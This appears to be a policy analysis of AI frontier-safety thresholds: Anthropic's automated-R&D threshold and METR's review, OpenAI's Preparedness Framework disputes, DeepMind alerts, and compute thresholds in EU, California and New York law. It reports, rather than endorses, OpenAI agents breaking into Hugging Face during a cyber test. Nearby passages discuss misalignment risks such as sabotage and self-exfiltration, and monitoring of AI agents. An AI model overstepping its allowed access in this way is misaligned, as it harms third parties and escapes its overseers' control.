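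Under the same model, if researchers became twice as productive, their methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (roughly the square root of two). In the example, better methods would then contribute 4.2 points instead of 3, raising the total from 6 points to 7.2. A company could therefore meet the threshold under the productivity reading while its models improved only about 20% faster. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in favor of the other reading, which sets a much more demanding threshold.

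By October 2026, the choice between versions of the threshold mattered. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because staff had voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. But even if staff had overestimated the effect several times over, the company would have met the productivity version of the threshold.

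### The July 2026 wording and the choice of baseline

Anthropic revised the policy again in July 2026, giving two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is progress at twice the baseline rate.

Zinner describes several conditions on the second route. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

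The policy compares the current pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Version 3.0 used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so that baseline must have covered progress in AI generally, not just at Anthropic.

The choice of baseline can decide whether the threshold is met, even when everyone agrees on the measurements. Suppose that Anthropic's models improved by 12 points in the latest year, and that before AI contributed much to research, they improved by 6 points a year on average and by 6.5 points a year during the fastest sustained period. Compared with the average, progress is 12 ÷ 6 = 2.0 times as fast, which meets the threshold. Compared with the fastest period, it is 12 ÷ 6.5 = 1.85 times as fast, which does not.

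A baseline taken from the fastest period is at least as high as the average for the same years, so it makes a doubling harder to reach. The reason to use it is that progress varies from year to year, and a company that compared a good year with an average one might mistake an ordinary fluctuation for the effect of AI. But someone still has to decide how long a fast period must last to count as "extended", and when AI began to contribute significantly.

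The July policy also set out what Anthropic planned to do at the threshold. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", it would record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It would also pursue ambitious security research and test its models systematically for unintended goals, partly by examining their internal workings. It would describe its progress in Risk Reports and send them to outside reviewers. The policy recommended stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

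### The August Risk Report and the figure of 1.97

In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had argued in the report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

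Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the initial speed-up in 2025, though it thought its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued. It rated the risk as "low". ai.rud.is found Anthropic noticeably less sure of its case than before, and noted that its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

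METR read the confidential version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. The company's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

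METR was right about this. The public wording was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and a difference of 0.03 is far too small to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The company had reason to think the true figure was lower, but it could have published its doubts with its estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning that should take effect before the danger is high. METR did not conclude that a crossing was likely, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking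 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

### METR's wider assessment

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

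METR received the unreleased models' scores but did not ask to try the models itself. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including the internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and obtained different answers depending on how it did the analysis:

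| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so the data could not show which was right.

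Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's later improvement and make the acceleration look larger than it is. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would be no reason to doubt the acceleration.

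METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

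This estimate shows that the July wording is ambiguous. In the invented example, progress rose from 6 points a year to 12. If AI accounts for 80% of the 6 extra points, it contributed 4.8 of them, and progress without AI would have been 7.2 points a year. Progress is then twice the historical average but only 1.67 times what it would have been without AI. The policy's first baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, could mean either 6 or 7.2 points a year.

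The lower figure fits the rest of the policy better. If the baseline already included the effects of hiring and other changes, AI would account for the entire doubling by definition, and the policy would not need a separate condition that AI account for a substantial part of it. American judges have similarly rejected some readings of the Endangered Species Act because they made part of the text redundant.

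### Cotra's conclusion and the redactions

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, because METR had found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it remained so fast. Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment.

METR's central estimate supports this reading only weakly. METR compared the latest year with the average for an earlier period, but according to Cotra's summary, the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The central estimate is so close to 2 that a slightly faster baseline would put Anthropic below the threshold. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if Anthropic expected the pace to keep rising, because the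 policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

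Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, the Associated Press reported (quoted by Brinsa).

This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it means that a company that had found a very effective way to accelerate research would have the strongest reason to hide the evidence. Officials could examine that evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

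### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic announced the crossing in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a company doing this to file a prospectus that describes the business and its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version, is dated 26 October. The company amended it twice in the next fifteen days, and Zinner compared the passages on the threshold:

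| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November.

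Anthropic announced in its prospectus, an unusual place for such news, that a safety threshold had been met. It had good reason to be candid there, because investors can sue over misleading statements. However, investors may welcome news that research is accelerating. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan, and reports Anthropic's view that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. So Anthropic would not necessarily have gained by denying that it had crossed the threshold.

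Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what its existing models had done so far. One day earlier is the date on the system card for the newest model it had released, Claude Mythos 5.2. In that document, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's entire research staff.

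Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card assessed one model while the prospectus described the direction of the company's research. That is probably right, but the policy made the confusion likely. A rate of progress describes a series of models, so it is unclear what it would mean for a single model to double it. Anthropic may have meant that using Mythos 5.2 was not enough to double the pace.

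It makes sense to count expectations because test scores show an acceleration only after the company has done the research that produced it. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Published estimates of the speed-up had also been rising quickly. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, about 1.7 in a later card, and 1.9 from METR. A company that waited for conclusive scores might take precautions for one generation of models after it had already built the next.

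But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share. The public therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's forecast is as well founded as the 45-year forecast behind the polar bear listing, for which the Fish and Wildlife Service had to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

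### What followed

The determination did not lead to an immediate halt or new published safeguards. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and still assessing the underlying data, and that further reports would follow. It also warned that as it used Claude to speed up its own work, it might lose sight of some processes, which could become difficult for people to understand and control.

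Anthropic had already carried out one of its plans for the threshold, which was to build an internal system that could find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. The work was useful, but Anthropic had set the goal in February and would have pursued it whether or not it crossed the threshold.

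Critics mostly objected that outsiders could see too little. Brinsa considered the most important problem to be the delay before the public learned of an acceleration, during which a model could already be helping to build its successor. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

Anthropic had proposed a partial remedy in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research was done by AI, how well the company oversaw the actions of its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor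 the published figures.

Regular figures of this kind would help outsiders notice a trend before Anthropic declared a threshold met. They would not show whether progress had doubled, because they measure the share of research that AI performs rather than how fast models improve. Outside evaluators could examine the confidential forecasts, but their conclusions would be more credible if Anthropic could not decide which evidence they published. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for laws to govern the pace of development.

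## OpenAI's High capability threshold and the dispute over its wording

Anthropic corrected the ambiguous wording of its research threshold months before anyone had to decide whether the company had met it. OpenAI acknowledged an ambiguity in its safety framework in February 2026, in the same document that announced a model to which the wording applied. On one reading, that model needed extra safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating a California law that had just begun to require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

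### Three categories and two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while one at Critical creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

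| Category | High | Critical | Vague terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the work without people | "meaningful", "highly dangerous", "novel" |
| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a goal | "reasonably hardened", "many", "critical", "novel" |
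| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | "highly performant", "mid-career", "several" |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021. Fixing the year stops the baseline from rising as AI improves. The fivefold speed-up is the most precise figure in the definitions and is far above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

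A High model needs protection against theft, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework does not list those safeguards, but it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified them.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, considers these scores with the other evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the panel, makes the final decision and can act without the panel. A board committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but no outside body has to confirm it.

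### Biology

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had activated safeguards against biological weapons on the same basis two months earlier. OpenAI treated later models the same way, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from four tests of the laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack:

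| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passed three tests when refusals were counted this way, but only two on its raw scores. OpenAI thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies might change this classification.

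Fourteen months after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was therefore still applying the biology threshold without a firm finding on whether its models had reached it. Better scores had not resolved that question at either OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High in cybersecurity, but expected models to do so soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category.

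OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit software, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. For example, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

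The difference in consistency was much smaller. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High, but the two models scored 87% and 90% on the consistency test. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

OpenAI considered a pass on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attacks that Irregular, a security company, gave it to plan and carry out. OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out the High level. On social media, however, Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards were the same either way, but Altman told the public that the model had reached High when OpenAI had not found that it had.

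### What the Midas Project alleged

The framework requires several safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity, including protection "against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. This means guarding against the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had violated California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards.

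OpenAI argued that the framework did not require the safeguards. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the model had not shown this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

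Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, giving the Midas Project's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

### Two readings of one table

The disputed passage is a table row, with one column describing the risk and the next listing the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column has no such condition. The Midas Project applied the safeguards as written, while OpenAI read the risk column's condition as applying to the safeguards too.

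The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Other items in the list have their own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. A separate table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy is High or Critical in any category. If the cybersecurity row applied only to models with that autonomy, as OpenAI reads it, the row would add little. OpenAI's reading is strained but possible, because the risk column describes what the safeguards are for, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control.

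The readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because an appendix lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously:

| What tests show about autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| The model lacks it | This evidence can meet the requirement | No requirement |
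| The tests are inconclusive | Safeguards required | Depends on how OpenAI treats the doubt |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row. OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, including a test of how well models use the command line. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

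OpenAI's two conclusions about the model are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target, which is one way to be High in cybersecurity, and it took precautions. It had no firm evidence of long-range autonomy and treated it as absent. But a model that could automate such an attack would come close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack as its example. The system card also describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the network tests, and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. OpenAI's decision is therefore open to criticism even if it interpreted the framework correctly.

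The 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework had contributed to the problem by moving long-range autonomy from the tracked categories to a list of "research categories", which have no High or Critical levels. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had objected that autonomy was emerging too quickly for this. OpenAI later relied on the absence of long-range autonomy, though it had set no threshold for it.

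California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but in February the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning explicitly in a later version of the Preparedness Framework. In May OpenAI (2026) instead published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 1 September OpenAI still linked to its April 2025 announcement when it referred to the Preparedness Framework.

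### Why a number would not have settled the dispute

The disagreement arose because the passage was ambiguous, with two distinct meanings. Even if every test had placed GPT-5.3-Codex far above the High level, the two sides would still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy. Adding either "only if the model has long-range autonomy" or "whether or not it does" would have settled it.

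Vagueness needs a different remedy. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A quantitative threshold could make "reasonably hardened" less vague, for instance by listing a hundred systems and stating how many a model must break into. But it would not show whether a condition in one column of a table applies to the next. Adding the words about autonomy would also not settle how long a "long-horizon" series of actions must be.

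An exact threshold can still leave room for dispute about which models it covers. According to Gallagher, Elon Musk's AI company xAI said in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

It also matters who resolves an ambiguity, and when. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading of its own text on the day it released the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release, which is reasonable even if its accusation was wrong. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A safety framework could similarly apply the stricter reading until the company publishes a revision, which would give the company a reason to look for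 ambiguities early.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible seemed to have met the Critical definition, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed. OpenAI maintained that its models up to then, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold.

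This time, the vague definition was part of the problem. One successful break-in does not show that a model can exploit "many" critical systems. The other route to Critical does not require many targets, but someone has to decide whether the attack was "novel" and the target "hardened". More evidence about the attack would help answer those questions, but it could not have settled what OpenAI's table meant.

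OpenAI soon faced the same question about Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

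Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of them in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

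OpenAI reached this finding in less than four weeks, though it had gone over a year without reaching one in biology. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works, but they cannot let a novice try to make a biological weapon.

The finding also raised a question about the framework's wording, which called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could argue that no halt was due before it made a firm finding, or that the controls it announced on 7 August were the specified safeguards. But in 2025 it had also expected to update the framework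 before any model reached Critical, and in August 2026 it was still only promising to do so.

Astra did not resolve the February dispute. OpenAI attributed the internal safeguards to the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously", which is consistent with OpenAI's reading of the table. But a Critical model needs safeguards during development whether or not it has long-range autonomy.

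### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework pairs them with early-warning tests, which have alert thresholds set below those levels. An alert means a model may soon reach the level, so the company should investigate further and prepare safeguards. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alert for cybersecurity, though Google judged that it had not reached the level.

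OpenAI's indicative thresholds instead show that a model may already have reached a level. Google's approach gives more warning but also more false alarms. It also lets Google acknowledge a worrying result without claiming that a model is dangerous. However, the alert threshold is useful only if Google tests each model that might cross it.

Gallagher describes a case in which Google may not have tested soon enough. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Although "material" is a vague word, a score that more than doubles is clearly a material increase. Google first told the Midas Project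 that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had done additional safety tests.

### Adjusting safeguards to rivals

OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that reducing them would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google is less specific in its 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry for a related reason.

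If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. Such clauses may also make companies more honest about what their models can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher.

But the least careful developer could then determine how much protection the others provide. OpenAI's safeguards would have to be better than that developer's, but the framework does not specify by how much. Each company could also argue that its own model adds little to an existing danger, even if several such models together add a great deal. OpenAI's duty to announce any reduction in safeguards therefore matters, because outsiders could at least challenge the company's reasons.

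## Training compute as a legal threshold in the EU, California and New York

Laws passed by the European Union, California and New York identify the most advanced AI models mainly by training compute, and do not depend on phrases like OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Using compute meant that legislators did not have to define general intelligence or agree on which abilities are dangerous. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training it, but can't test its abilities until it exists.

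But training compute measures what goes into a model, not what it can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

### How to estimate training compute

A common estimate uses a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

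Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under California's threshold of 10^26.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so N should include only those active parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Kimi K2 was nevertheless a stronger model than Llama 3.1.

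The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. Developers have to add the operations used in this stage separately.

### The EU's presumption

The legal test in the EU's AI Act is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that provides a model with these capabilities must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

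Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities. The company can contest this, but its argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, which cites guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025. Meta would have a good case for Llama 3.1 today, since many models are now far more capable.

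Under this definition, a model can stop counting as having high-impact capabilities because competitors have improved, even though it can still do everything it could before. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the newest models, whose risks nobody yet understands, but less so for a danger such as help with biological weapons, which does not shrink when a better model appears. OpenAI avoided this problem in its biology threshold by comparing models with the tools of 2021.

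The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, test results, autonomy and the number of users. The Commission could therefore consider a model like Kimi K2, although it would have to justify the designation instead of relying on the presumption.

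The Act still relies on the idea of generality, since it covers only general-purpose models. Springlex's *Annex XIII* quotes the definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is as vague as most definitions of AGI, though it sets a much lower bar. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance firm, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. Models that make images or video from text can also qualify.

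That number is only indicative. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as many operations. So officials still have to judge whether unusual models are general-purpose, but they can classify an ordinary chatbot without discussing what generality means.

These provisions have applied to companies since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order companies to withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

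The EU's legislators expected the threshold to go out of date. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, calls it an "initial threshold" that should change with algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026.

### California's and New York's definitions

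California's Senate Bill 53, the law that a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating, took effect in January 2026. The California Department of Technology sets out its three main definitions:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A **frontier developer** has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
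- A **large frontier developer** also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A smaller company that passes only the compute test must publish a less detailed report on each frontier model it releases.

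California's compute threshold is a strict cutoff, whereas the EU's creates a presumption. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities, and no official can designate a model below the threshold as one. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million, dropped provisions on models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition.

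California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A training-compute threshold does well on the first two criteria.

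California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold. In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this might require another law.

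New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then amended it to follow California's definitions closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws differ more in what companies must do. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

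### Capable models below 10^26

Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, many leading models were below its threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability.

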